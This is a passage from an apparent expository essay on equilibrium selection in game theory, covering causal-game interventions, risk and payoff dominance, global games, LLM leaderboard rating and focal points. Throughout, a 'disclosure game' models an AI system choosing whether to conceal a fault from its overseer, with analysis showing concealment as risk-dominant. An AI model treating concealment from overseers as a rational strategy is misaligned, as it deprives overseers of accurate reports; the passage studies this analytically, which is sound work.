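The answer to a question such as "what is the worker's expected payoff?" depends on the players' policies, and the game doesn't determine which policies they will choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer as the set of values across all the rational outcomes. For the worker's expected payoff, this set is {7/2, 4, 5}.

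Evidence can rule out some equilibria. If we learn that the worker went to university, we can discard the equilibria in which nobody goes. If everybody goes, the worker's expected payoff is still 7/2. If only some go, a worker who went must be hard-working and certain of a job, and gets 5 − 1 = 4. The answer is therefore {7/2, 4}. If we learn instead that the worker's policy is always to go, only the equilibria in which everybody goes remain, and the answer is 7/2.

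An analyst who wants a definite answer can ask whether a statement is true in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. For example, the worker gets 5 in some equilibrium and at least 7/2 in every equilibrium. The analyst can also report the lowest and highest values, here 7/2 and 5.

Another option is to give each equilibrium a probability and take the average, but the game doesn't specify these probabilities. Equal weights on the three kinds of equilibrium give (5 + 4 + 7/2)/3, or about 4.17. But two of the three kinds contain infinitely many equilibria, one for each hiring probability the firm might choose in a situation that never arises. These hiring probabilities cover an interval of length 1 when nobody goes and 3/5 when everybody goes. Spreading the weight evenly over them gives an average of (5 × 1 + 7/2 × 3/5)/(8/5), or about 4.44. Each average treats the equilibria equally in a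 different sense, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

### Interventions that the other player does or doesn't know about

If someone forces the worker to go to university, the effect depends on whether the firm knows. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "post-policy" if it comes after the players have settled on their policies, so nobody can adapt, and "pre-policy" if the players know of it when they choose. The terms describe what the players know, which need not match the order of events in the game.

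If the firm doesn't know, it keeps the policy it had. The worker pays 3/2 on average for university, since either temperament is equally likely. In the equilibria where some or all workers go, the firm hires everyone who went, so the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the equilibria where nobody goes, the firm would hire a worker who went with probability q, so the worker gets

5q − 3/2.

Hammond and colleagues report the answer as {−3/2, 7/2}, the values for q = 0 and q = 1. But they allow q to be anything from 0 to 1, and they define the answer to include the value for every rational outcome, so it should be the whole interval from −3/2 to 7/2. The reported pair gives the correct bounds but omits the payoffs in between, such as the worker's payoff of 1 when q is 1/2.

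Their example of an intervention that the firm knows about is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. The firm then learns nothing about temperament from attendance, so it hires everyone. The worker gets 5 minus half of 3/2, which is 17/4. Unlike in the earlier intervention, the firm is informed and only half of the workers go. To isolate the effect of information, we can suppose that every worker has to go and the firm knows it. The firm then hires everyone, and the worker gets 7/2.

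| Question about the worker's expected payoff | Answer |
|---|---|
| No further information | {7/2, 4, 5} |
| We learn that the worker went | {7/2, 4} |
| Worker has to go, firm doesn't know | every value from −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Worker has to go, firm knows | 7/2 |
| Lottery sends half of workers, firm knows | 17/4 |

Even when an intervention leads to a single payoff for the worker, whether it helps can depend on which equilibrium would have been played without it. The lottery always gives the worker 17/4, which is 3/4 more than the worker would get if everybody went, 1/4 more than if some went, and 3/4 less than if nobody went. By contrast, secretly forcing the worker to go never helps. The worker loses between 3/2 and 13/2 if nobody would otherwise have gone, loses 1/2 if some would have, and is unaffected if everybody would have.

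The same distinction matters in the disclosure game. If someone secretly makes the overseer lenient, the AI system keeps its original policy and discloses with probability 1, 0 or 2/3, depending on which equilibrium the players were in. If the AI system knows that the overseer has to be lenient, it discloses for certain, so the intervention has only one outcome even though the original game has three equilibria. Forcing the AI system to disclose is similar. If the overseer knows, it chooses leniency and both players get 4. If it doesn't know, the AI system gets 4, 0 or 8/3.

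### Which equilibrium would the players have chosen?

Counterfactual questions combine evidence about what happened with a hypothetical change. For example, given that the worker did not go to university, what would their payoff have been if they had gone? Hammond and colleagues use the evidence to update what we know about the actual situation, then make the change and work out the result. If the firm doesn't know about the change, both players' policies stay the same.

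Hammond and colleagues report 7/2 as the only answer to this question, but the free probability q again allows others. If nobody goes, the worker's payoff would have been 5q − 3/2, which ranges from −3/2 to 7/2 as q goes from 0 to 1. If some go, a worker who stayed away is hard-working with probability 1/3 and would have got 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3. This value is already in that range, so the full set of answers is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2.

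Counterfactual answers can also depend on how players randomize. A firm that hires with probability 4/5 might roll a die, consult a list or use some other method, and these methods can have different implications for what the firm would have done in a situation that did not happen. The payoffs don't determine the method. Hammond and colleagues assume that each random choice is independent, so the result of a player's randomization in one situation, or under one decision rule, gives no information about the result in another situation or under another rule.

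The question is harder when the players know about the change, because they may adopt new policies and the changed game may have several equilibria of its own. To answer it, we need to know how much we can infer from the equilibrium they played about the one they would have played in the changed game. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't help, because it applies to each game separately.

Hammond and colleagues offer two principles. Under the "simplicity" principle, which they use in most of the paper, the analyst recomputes every decision rule and accepts all the rational outcomes of the changed game. This can discard useful evidence. Suppose that, before the disclosure game starts, a developer picks one of two logging tools that suit it equally well, and we learn that it picked the first. A later change to the overseer's payoffs can't have affected this choice. But if we recompute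 every decision rule, we have to accept that the developer might have picked the second.

Under the "closest possible world" principle, the analyst keeps as much of the actual outcome as possible. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm that works through the decision rules in order of dependence, treating rules that depend on each other as one block. It keeps what the evidence established about a block only if the change does not alter the block's set of rational responses. The developer's choice would meet this condition.

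But the AI system's and the overseer's rules in the disclosure game form a single block, and a small change in payoffs can make that block fail the test. Suppose we know that the AI system concealed and the overseer was strict, and we ask what would have happened if concealing from a lenient overseer gave the AI system 2.5 instead of 3. The two pure equilibria would be the same, but in the mixed one the overseer would be lenient with probability 4/7 instead of 2/3. This changes the set of equilibria, so the algorithm recomputes both rules and readmits the disclosure equilibrium. That seems too cautious, because concealment with a strict overseer is a strict equilibrium before and after the change, and neither player has gained a reason to leave it. A better answer would need a theory of how players get from one situation to another, which the causal graph doesn't contain.

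### Home insurance

Hammond and colleagues' largest example shows how much can depend on this link between equilibria. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, proposed to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. It expected the ban to reduce switching between insurers and leave customers better off on average. The researchers built a simple model with two insurers, using British data from 2013 to 2018. In the model, 72 per cent of customers are willing to switch, and switching costs them £38. The researchers assume 60 per cent of customers start with the first insurer.

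Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and existing customers £244. The £38 difference equals the cost of switching, so customers who are willing to switch are indifferent between switching and staying. The share of all customers who switch is 0 if neither insurer's willing customers do, 28.8 per cent if only the second insurer's do, 43.2 per cent if only the first's do, and 72 per cent if both do. After the ban, the first insurer charges everyone £288 and the second charges everyone £250. Only the first insurer's willing customers are now indifferent, so the share is 0 or 43.2 per cent.

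With equal weight on each rational outcome, the average share falls from 36 to 21.6 per cent. Hammond and colleagues take this fall of 14.4 percentage points to confirm the regulator's prediction that switching would decline. Without the weights, however, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If we can infer nothing about the outcome after the ban from the outcome before it, switching could fall by as much as 72 percentage points or rise by as much as 43.2.

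Customers more plausibly break ties the same way before and after the ban. Switching then falls by 28.8 points if the second insurer's customers used to switch, and stays the same if they did not. The average over the four possible habits is again a fall of 14.4 points, but switching never rises. Predicting that the ban will not increase switching therefore requires an assumption about how equilibria carry over, but no probabilities.

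Contrary to what the regulator expected, customers' average gain from buying a policy falls from £52 to about £23 in every rational outcome, so this prediction doesn't depend on which outcome is selected. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, both insurers would charge £224 for a policy that customers value at £296, and the average gain would be £72. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, so these figures illustrate the method and are weak evidence about the real market.

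### The cost of computing an answer

A two-by-two game takes a few minutes to solve by hand, but larger games can be very hard. Hammond and colleagues note that finding even one approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general way to find it.

Questions about "some equilibrium" or "every equilibrium" are harder still, because finding one equilibrium may not answer them. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff, or one in which the players use only certain strategies. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm,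 2008) showed that many such questions remain NP-hard in symmetric games, including whether a player ever uses a particular strategy in equilibrium.

If deceiving is one of an agent's strategies, whether the agent deceives in some equilibrium is a question of this kind. Whether it deceives in every equilibrium is no easier to settle, because answering no requires finding an equilibrium in which it never deceives. A simple method is to pick a set of strategies for each of the two players, check whether there is an equilibrium in which each player uses exactly those strategies with positive probability, and repeat this for every pair of sets. There are (2^10 − 1)^2, or about a million, pairs if each player has 10 strategies, and about a trillion if each has 20.

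Researchers in rational verification, a field of computer science, ask the same two questions about systems of interacting programs that run indefinitely. Each program has a goal, such as "every request eventually receives a reply". The E-Nash problem is to decide whether a given property of the whole system holds in some equilibrium, and the A-Nash problem is to decide whether it holds in every equilibrium. If the goals are written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing behaviour over time, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. These are worst-case results, so small systems may still be manageable.

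The causal graph can make equilibria faster to find when a game splits into parts. Hammond and colleagues tested this on games with up to nine players, in which pairs played matching pennies and one further player wanted everyone to show heads. The standard game tree for these games has no self-contained parts, so a solver has to handle all the players at once. A solver that uses the graph can treat each pair separately, and with nine players it found an equilibrium about a thousand times faster. The disclosure game would not benefit, because its two decision rules depend on each other.

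Hammond and colleagues also maintain PyCID, an open-source program that finds all the pure equilibria of a causal game and, in two-player games, all the mixed ones. Users have to be careful with games like the hiring game, because no finite list can contain every value of q.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, write that practical applications of causal game theory "remain limited", partly because the models are hard to understand and implement. They also point out that every type of game requires information about the players' payoffs, which is hard to collect. Errors in the payoffs can change which equilibria exist. If the AI system in the disclosure game got 5 instead of 3 from concealing a fault from a lenient overseer, concealment would be dominant and the disclosure equilibrium would disappear.

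## Which equilibrium do payoff dominance and risk dominance pick?

An analyst who knows every payoff in the disclosure game still has to choose between its equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten proposed the best-known rules for such choices in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They wanted a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game using only the game's mathematical structure, ignoring history, custom and the names of the actions. Their theory uses two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. In the disclosure game, payoff dominance selects disclosure and risk dominance selects concealment.

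### The two criteria

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the disclosure game, that is disclosure with leniency.

Risk dominance depends on how much each player loses by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, we multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Van Damme illustrates both criteria with a stag hunt that has the same payoffs as the disclosure game.

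| | Disclosure with leniency | Concealment with strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff | 4 | 2 |
| Each player's loss from deviating alone | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the losses | 1 | 4 |
| Confidence in the other player needed | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last row comes from the losses. The belief threshold for cooperating is the loss at the concealment equilibrium divided by the sum of the losses at both equilibria, or 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If we drew each player's belief at random between 0 and 1, the probability that both would want to cooperate is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the probability that neither would is 4/9.

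The cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominant when the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1, so one player's threshold can be high if the other's is low. Suppose the overseer got −1 instead of 3 from being strict with an AI system that discloses. It would then lose 5 by leaving the disclosure equilibrium, and disclosure would be risk-dominant, by 5 to 4. The AI system's threshold would still be 2/3, but the overseer's would fall to 2/7, making the sum just below 1.

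Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule from four requirements. First, either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie. Second, they tie if the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different one. Third, whether they tie or one dominates depends only on the players' best responses. Fourth, if an equilibrium ties with or dominates the other, it dominates after a player's payoff at that equilibrium rises.

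To derive the product, we use the fact that a player's best responses don't change if we subtract a constant from all its payoffs against a given action of the other player, or multiply all its payoffs by a positive number. With suitable subtractions, each player gets its deviation loss at each equilibrium and 0 elsewhere. If the two products are equal, we can then rescale one player's payoffs so that one player gets x and y at the two equilibria while the other gets y and x. The two equilibria are symmetric in this game, so they tie, and raising a payoff at either one breaks the tie in its favour.

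Payoff dominance does not meet the requirement about best responses. Let us subtract 3 from each player's payoff in the disclosure game whenever the other player cooperates:

| | Overseer is lenient | Overseer is strict |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AI conceals | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The subtraction doesn't change any best response or threshold, because neither player controls the other's action. Concealment is still risk-dominant, but now it is payoff-dominant too. Those who think a rational player should only compare its own options will count this change against payoff dominance, while those who think rational players should look for the outcome that is best for both will find it reasonable.

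### The tracing procedure

The product rule above covers only two-by-two games. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using the tracing procedure. This procedure models how players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect could reason their way to one.

Each player begins with a preliminary belief about what the other will do. In the disclosure game, the overseer supposes that the AI system gives some probability z to the overseer being lenient. The AI system would disclose if z were above 2/3. The overseer treats every value of z from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it gives disclosure a probability of 1/3. By the same reasoning, the AI system gives leniency a probability of 1/3.

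These beliefs do not form an equilibrium, so the players adjust them. Each player evaluates its actions by putting weight 1 − t on its preliminary belief and weight t on the other player's current plan, and t rises gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the AI system expects 4/3 from disclosing and 7/3 from concealing, so it plans to conceal, and the overseer likewise plans to be strict. As t rises, each player's plan makes the other's more attractive, so neither player switches, and the procedure ends at concealment.

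It takes more work if the players' first plans clash. Suppose the AI system began by giving leniency a probability of 0.9, while the overseer gave disclosure only 0.5. The AI system would plan to disclose and the overseer to be strict. The AI system would want to switch when

3.6(1 − t) = 2t + 2.9(1 − t),

which is at t ≈ 0.26. The overseer would want to switch at t = 1/3. The AI system reaches its switching point first, so they end at concealment. Had the overseer begun at 0.6, it would have switched at t = 1/6, before the AI system, and they would have ended at disclosure.

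The preliminary beliefs therefore determine the outcome, and it is not obvious that rational players should start from the ones Harsanyi and Selten chose. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, criticize a simpler argument that assigns equal probabilities to the other player's actions. If this were the right way to reason, the other player could predict the resulting choice and would respond to it with certainty, so the equal probabilities would be wrong. The tracing procedure avoids part of this objection because its final beliefs are correct. But it still starts from a uniform distribution over z, and the only argument for that distribution is that the players have no reason to favour any other.

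Risk dominance can also be circular in larger games, because one equilibrium may risk-dominate a second, which risk-dominates a third, which risk-dominates the first.

### Why payoff dominance came first

In Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, payoff dominance takes precedence when the two criteria conflict. They argued that risk matters only to players who are uncertain about each other, and that rational players have no reason to be uncertain when one equilibrium is best for everyone. On this view, the AI system should disclose and the overseer should be lenient, because each can see that the other wants the same outcome.

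A related argument draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to cooperate. They know this, so they can cooperate without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that such arguments come close to assuming that players reason as a group. Their counterexample is a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to accept, but accepting pays only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

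Harsanyi and Selten had to add payoff dominance as a separate principle because it doesn't follow from individual rationality. Gold and Colman show this with the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and 0 if their choices differ. Although High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant and seems the obvious choice, each player has a reason to choose it only if they expect the other to, so their reasoning is circular, as in the disclosure game.

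Gold and Colman's solution is team reasoning. A player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part in it. Team reasoning differs from caring about the other player's payoff. Suppose the players in the disclosure game each cared equally about both payoffs, and we could compare the payoffs on one scale. Each would get 4 at disclosure with leniency, 2 at concealment with strictness and 1.5 otherwise. The threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/6, so disclosure would become risk-dominant, but concealment with strictness would still be an equilibrium. Team reasoners would not choose it, because they choose between combinations of actions and disclosure with leniency is the best one.

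Team reasoning justifies disclosure only if each player knows that the other reasons in this way. Gold and Colman see probably insurmountable problems with proving that rationality requires people to identify with a group, and they consider moral arguments more promising. Under this defence of payoff dominance, each player therefore has to judge whether the other thinks of the two of them as a team, instead of whether the other will cooperate. An overseer may find that no easier to judge about an AI system.

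### Can a promise make cooperation safe?

Harsanyi later abandoned the payoff-dominance principle. According to Gold and Colman, an argument that Robert Aumann published in 1990 persuaded him. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) instead proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and estimating from this how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. The solution is the equilibrium with the highest estimated probability, even if the players prefer another.

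Aumann argued that players may learn nothing about what they will do from an unenforceable agreement to play the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Neither player would gain by breaking such an agreement, so one might otherwise expect players who can talk beforehand to reach that equilibrium.

Suppose the AI system in the disclosure game promises to disclose. Leniency from the overseer raises the system's payoff from 0 to 4 if it discloses and from 2 to 3 if it conceals, so the system has a reason to make the promise whatever it intends to do. An overseer who understands this learns nothing from the promise. The system likewise learns nothing from a promise of leniency, because the overseer prefers disclosure whether it plans to be lenient or strict.

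In Aumann's example, the players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Cooperating is therefore better only if the other player is more than 7/8 likely to cooperate. A promise to cooperate would have to be very convincing to make a player that confident, and Aumann argues that it should not convince the player at all.

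Harsanyi and Selten knew of this argument when they finished their book. They replied in a postscript that communication alone may not produce the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to assume it from the beginning. This position is consistent, but it gives someone who doubts the principle no reason to accept it.

A better reply is that Aumann shows the overseer need not believe the promise, but doesn't show that believing it would be a mistake. If the overseer believes the promise and is lenient, the AI system does best to keep its word, so this is an equilibrium of the game with a promise. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the overseer is strict and the AI system conceals regardless of what it said. Talking therefore adds a way to reach disclosure, but the players still need some reason to expect promises to be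 believed and kept.

Aumann's objection also depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt with a deer worth 2 and a hare worth 1, a hunter who intends to catch a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt the deer. If the AI system got 1 instead of 3 from concealing a fault from a lenient overseer, a system that intended to conceal would want the overseer to be strict. It would then have a reason not to promise disclosure, so the overseer could take such a promise seriously. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found this dependence in experiments. Communication moved play towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but agreements were fragile in games where the objection applies.

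A penalty for breaking promises would have a similar effect. If the penalty lowered the AI system's payoff by more than 1, the system would get less than 2 by promising to disclose and then concealing from a lenient overseer, but it could get 2 by making no promise and concealing from a strict overseer. A system that planned to conceal would then do better to make no promise, so a promise would be evidence that it planned to disclose.

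### How a little uncertainty selects the risk-dominant equilibrium

The arguments for risk dominance so far rest on requirements that seem reasonable or on a particular account of how beliefs form. Carlsson and van Damme instead showed that in two-by-two games, players who observe the payoffs with slight private errors will play the risk-dominant equilibrium. They need to assume only one thing about each other, which is that each avoids dominated strategies, knows that the other does too, and so on. Economists call such models global games, because the players have to consider a range of possible games to know what to do in one of them.

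We can apply this method to the disclosure game by adding a bonus b to each player's payoff from its cooperative action, whatever the other player does. The bonus may be negative. If the AI system gives leniency a probability of p, its gain from disclosing instead of concealing is

4p + b − (2 + p) = 3p − 2 + b.

If b is above 2, this gain is positive even when p = 0, so cooperating is dominant. If b is below −1, the gain is negative even when p = 1, so not cooperating is dominant. When b is between −1 and 2, both pure equilibria exist, as in the original disclosure game, where b = 0.

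Now suppose that neither player sees b exactly. b is drawn from −2 to 3, with every value equally likely, and each player gets a private reading of it that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. All errors in this range are equally likely, and the two players' errors are independent. For the readings that matter here, a player's best estimate of b is the reading itself.

A player whose reading is above 2 cooperates whatever it expects the other player to do. If its reading is exactly 2, the other player's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other player cooperates with a probability of at least 1/2. The gain from cooperating is then at least 3/2 − 2 + 2 = 1.5, so the player cooperates. A player with a slightly lower reading also cooperates, because the other player is still likely enough to have a reading above 2. This argument holds down to a reading of about 1.86.

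Both players can work this out, so each now knows that the other will cooperate at any reading above 1.86, and they can repeat the argument from there. In general, if players certainly cooperate at every reading above some boundary k, a player whose reading is exactly k gains at least

3/2 − 2 + k = k − 0.5

from cooperating. This is positive as long as k is above 0.5, so the boundary keeps moving down until it reaches 0.5.

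The same reasoning works from the other end. Players with readings below −1 do not cooperate. If no player with a reading below some boundary k cooperates, a player whose reading is k expects cooperation with probability at most 1/2, so its gain from cooperating is at most k − 0.5. This is negative as long as k is below 0.5, so the boundary moves up until it reaches 0.5. The two boundaries meet there, so every reading except 0.5 leaves a player only one reasonable action.

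The cutoff is the bonus at which risk dominance switches from concealment to disclosure. With a bonus of b, each player loses 1 + b by leaving the disclosure equilibrium and 2 − b by leaving the concealment equilibrium. Risk dominance compares the products of these losses, (1 + b)² and (2 − b)², which are equal when b = 0.5. The original game has b = 0, which is below the cutoff, so both players fail to cooperate. Making the errors smaller does not help, because the cutoff does not depend on their size.

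This is surprising, because a player with a reading of 0 knows that b is between −0.1 and 0.1, where disclosure with leniency would be an equilibrium if both players could see b. But the other player's reading might be as low as −0.2. A player with that reading would have to allow for a reading of −0.4, and so on. After six steps the readings fall below −1, where concealing is dominant. The players know the payoffs almost perfectly, but the payoffs are not common knowledge, which would require that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

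Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) explain the general logic in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* and extend it to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their parts. In the disclosure game, concealment with strictness is 1/3-dominant, while disclosure with leniency is only 2/3-dominant. An equilibrium is the only one to survive if its p is below the "belief potential" of the players' information, which measures how strongly beliefs about one situation spread to other situations through what players believe about each other's beliefs. Concealment therefore meets this condition at a much lower belief potential than disclosure would.

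### The kind of uncertainty matters

The global-games result depends on the readings being private. If someone announces b to both players together, it becomes common knowledge, and both equilibria return for any value between −1 and 2. A slightly inaccurate announcement can have the same effect. The derivation relied on a player at the boundary thinking that the other's reading was equally likely to be higher or lower. If a public report puts b at 1 and is far more accurate than the private readings, a player with a reading of 0.5 will conclude that its own reading is probably too low and the other's is probably higher. When players rely mostly on the public report, their private readings hardly affect what they do, and they can coordinate on either equilibrium.

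The players' uncertainty also has to concern something that affects both of them. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast hunters who each estimate how many hares are in the forest with hunters who may each meet a hare by chance. Suppose that each player in the disclosure game has a small, independent probability ε of having a private reason never to cooperate, and otherwise has the usual payoffs. If ordinary overseers are lenient, an ordinary AI system gives leniency a probability of 1 − ε, so it still discloses as long as ε is at most 1/3. Concealment with strictness also remains an equilibrium, so this kind of independent uncertainty, which Harsanyi used to interpret mixed equilibria, does not select either one. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that whether to model uncertainty as shared or independent depends on the situation.

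In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a more troubling result about the actions that survive when we repeatedly eliminate those that are never best responses. If the players consider a wide enough range of payoffs possible, then for any surviving action, some slight change in the players' information makes it the only one to survive. The change is slight in the sense that the players' beliefs about the payoffs, about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level, stay almost the same. All four actions in the disclosure game survive, so an analyst can obtain either disclosure or concealment by choosing the right change in information.

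The following constructed perturbation selects disclosure. The AI system's possible states of information are numbered 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the overseer's are numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on. The players are always in neighbouring states. In state 0, the AI system has a bonus large enough to make disclosing dominant. In every other state, a player has its usual payoffs and assigns probability 3/4 to the other player being one state lower and 1/4 to the other being one state higher.

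An overseer in state 1 therefore expects disclosure with probability at least 3/4. This exceeds 2/3, so the overseer is lenient. An AI system in state 2 then expects leniency with probability at least 3/4, so it discloses, and the same reasoning applies in each higher state. In state 1,000, disclosing is still the AI system's only reasonable action, even though it is certain that the payoffs are those of the original game, certain that the overseer is certain of this, and so on for hundreds of levels.

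Risk dominance keeps one advantage, which is that in a chain like this a tiny probability of unusual payoffs can rule out disclosure but not concealment. To select disclosure, a player must give the lower state a probability above 2/3. Each pair of neighbouring states is then less than half as likely as the pair before it, so the pair containing state 0 must have a probability above 1/2, and unusual payoffs could not be rare. To select concealment, we would make concealing dominant in state 0, and players would need to give the lower state a probability above 1/3. If they give it 0.4, each pair is one and a half times as likely as the one before it, so in a long enough finite chain the pair containing state 0 can be as unlikely as we like. Risk dominance is thus a better guide when the payoffs are almost certainly as they seem but players are unsure what others think of them. It is a poor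 guide when both players have observed a public event.

### More than two players

With two players, the product of losses, the tracing procedure and noisy private readings all select the same equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson show that this is no longer true in larger groups. They compare four theories in stag hunts where each player chooses between a safe action that pays x and a risky one whose payoff rises with the number of players who choose it.

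In the simplest version, the risky action pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. The table gives the value of x below which each theory selects the risky action.

| Basis of selection | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tracing procedure | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Noisy private readings of x | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Each other player equally likely to take either action | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

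If three players could each get 0.35 from the safe action, the product of losses and the tracing procedure would select the risky action, while the other two theories would select the safe one. The economist Werner Güth proposed using the product, but van Damme and Carlsson find it odd that the number of players doesn't affect which action it selects, since a stag hunt that needs ten hunters is plainly riskier than one that needs two.

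The theories disagree because they make different assumptions about how the other players' choices are related. In the last row of the table, each of the nine others independently chooses the risky action with probability 1/2, so the chance that all nine do is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. With noisy readings, the others' choices are correlated because everyone is estimating the same x. A player at the cutoff considers every number of risky choices among the others, from zero to nine, equally likely, so the chance that all nine choose the risky action is 1 in 10. The tracing procedure treats the others' choices as independent, but assumes that each player chooses the risky action with probability 1 − x.

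Selection theories can also conflict with a more basic principle, the repeated elimination of dominated strategies. In some games, this elimination leaves only one equilibrium. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, showed that Harsanyi and Selten's theory can select a different one, even if payoff dominance is removed from the theory.

### Ranking language models

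These issues arise in a recent method for rating language models. Popular leaderboards have people compare two models' answers to prompts that users submit, and rate each model by its average success. If users submit many similar prompts, a model can rise by being good at that one kind of task. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating models with a game instead.

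In the game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. The king and the rebel each do well if their own model gives the better answer, but the rebel gets the worst possible payoff if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player's payoff rises with the difference in quality between the two answers. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched from its equilibrium strategy to that model, so which models rate well can depend on the equilibrium.

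Liu and colleagues applied the method to 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. They found 80 pure equilibria, which come from five combinations of a prompt and the king's model, each with 16 possible choices for the rebel. The equilibria differ even in which model the king chooses, with Gemini 1.5 Pro in two of the five combinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one.

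Liu and colleagues select an equilibrium using a method that resembles the tracing procedure. Players first choose almost at random, then respond more and more sharply to differences in payoff until their strategies approach an equilibrium. In the disclosure game, this method selects concealment, because concealing gives 2.5 and disclosing gives 2 against an overseer who is lenient half the time.

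However, the starting point depends on how many actions we list. If we listed three interchangeable ways to disclose and three to be lenient, players choosing at random would each cooperate with probability 3/4. This is above the threshold of 2/3, so the path would lead to disclosure, even though the game would be essentially the same. Liu and colleagues correct for this by choosing a starting point that treats duplicate actions as a single action. In their data, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place under this method after they added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make it look bad, whereas 250 substantially lowered its conventional rating. They caution that a Gemini model judged the answers and may have been biased towards Gemini models.

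They also argue that their equilibrium is risk-dominant. To test this, they searched for 127 other mixed equilibria with ratings as different as possible. All 128 equilibria, including their own, were approximate. They then calculated each player's payoff from playing its part in one equilibrium when the others might be playing theirs in different ones. The players first treated all 128 as equally likely, then gradually gave more weight to those with higher payoffs. The selected equilibrium gave the three players the highest total payoff.

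This is evidence that the selected equilibrium is relatively safe when players fail to coordinate, but it doesn't establish risk dominance in Harsanyi and Selten's sense. Their definition compares two equilibria at a time through the tracing procedure and doesn't add up payoffs across players. The test also covers only the mixed equilibria that the search found. Finding others could change the result, because each equilibrium's score depends on which others the players consider possible.

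## How do focal points settle what the payoffs leave open?

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by using the history, customs and labels that Harsanyi and Selten later left out of their theory. He asked a group of students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. Any time and place would do as long as both people chose the same ones, so the game has a huge number of equally good equilibria. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

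In a simpler question, two people win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. Schelling reported that 36 people answered heads and 6 answered tails. Two people drawn at random from this group would match with probability (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for two people who choose by tossing coins.

A focal point is an equilibrium that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, note that Schelling also counted equilibria that stand out because of their payoffs, an earlier conversation or a shared precedent. In this sense, the disclosure equilibrium might be focal because both players prefer it. But labels, conversations and precedents don't appear in a payoff table, and they can favour either equilibrium.

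### Conventions and precedents

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, both got a busy signal, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller would call back.

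For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, and a different regularity must also have been possible, such as the other person calling back. An observer who knew only the payoffs from calling and waiting could not work out which rule Oberlin had. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, traces many of the main ideas in the theory of convention to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

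A precedent gives players a reason to expect the same solution again, and each further success strengthens that expectation. But no new situation is identical to the old one, so the players also have to agree on what counts as "the same". Suppose the line fails twice in one evening, after a different person placed the call each time. "The original caller" could now mean the person who called first or the person who called most recently. The precedent helps only if one reading stands out to both players.

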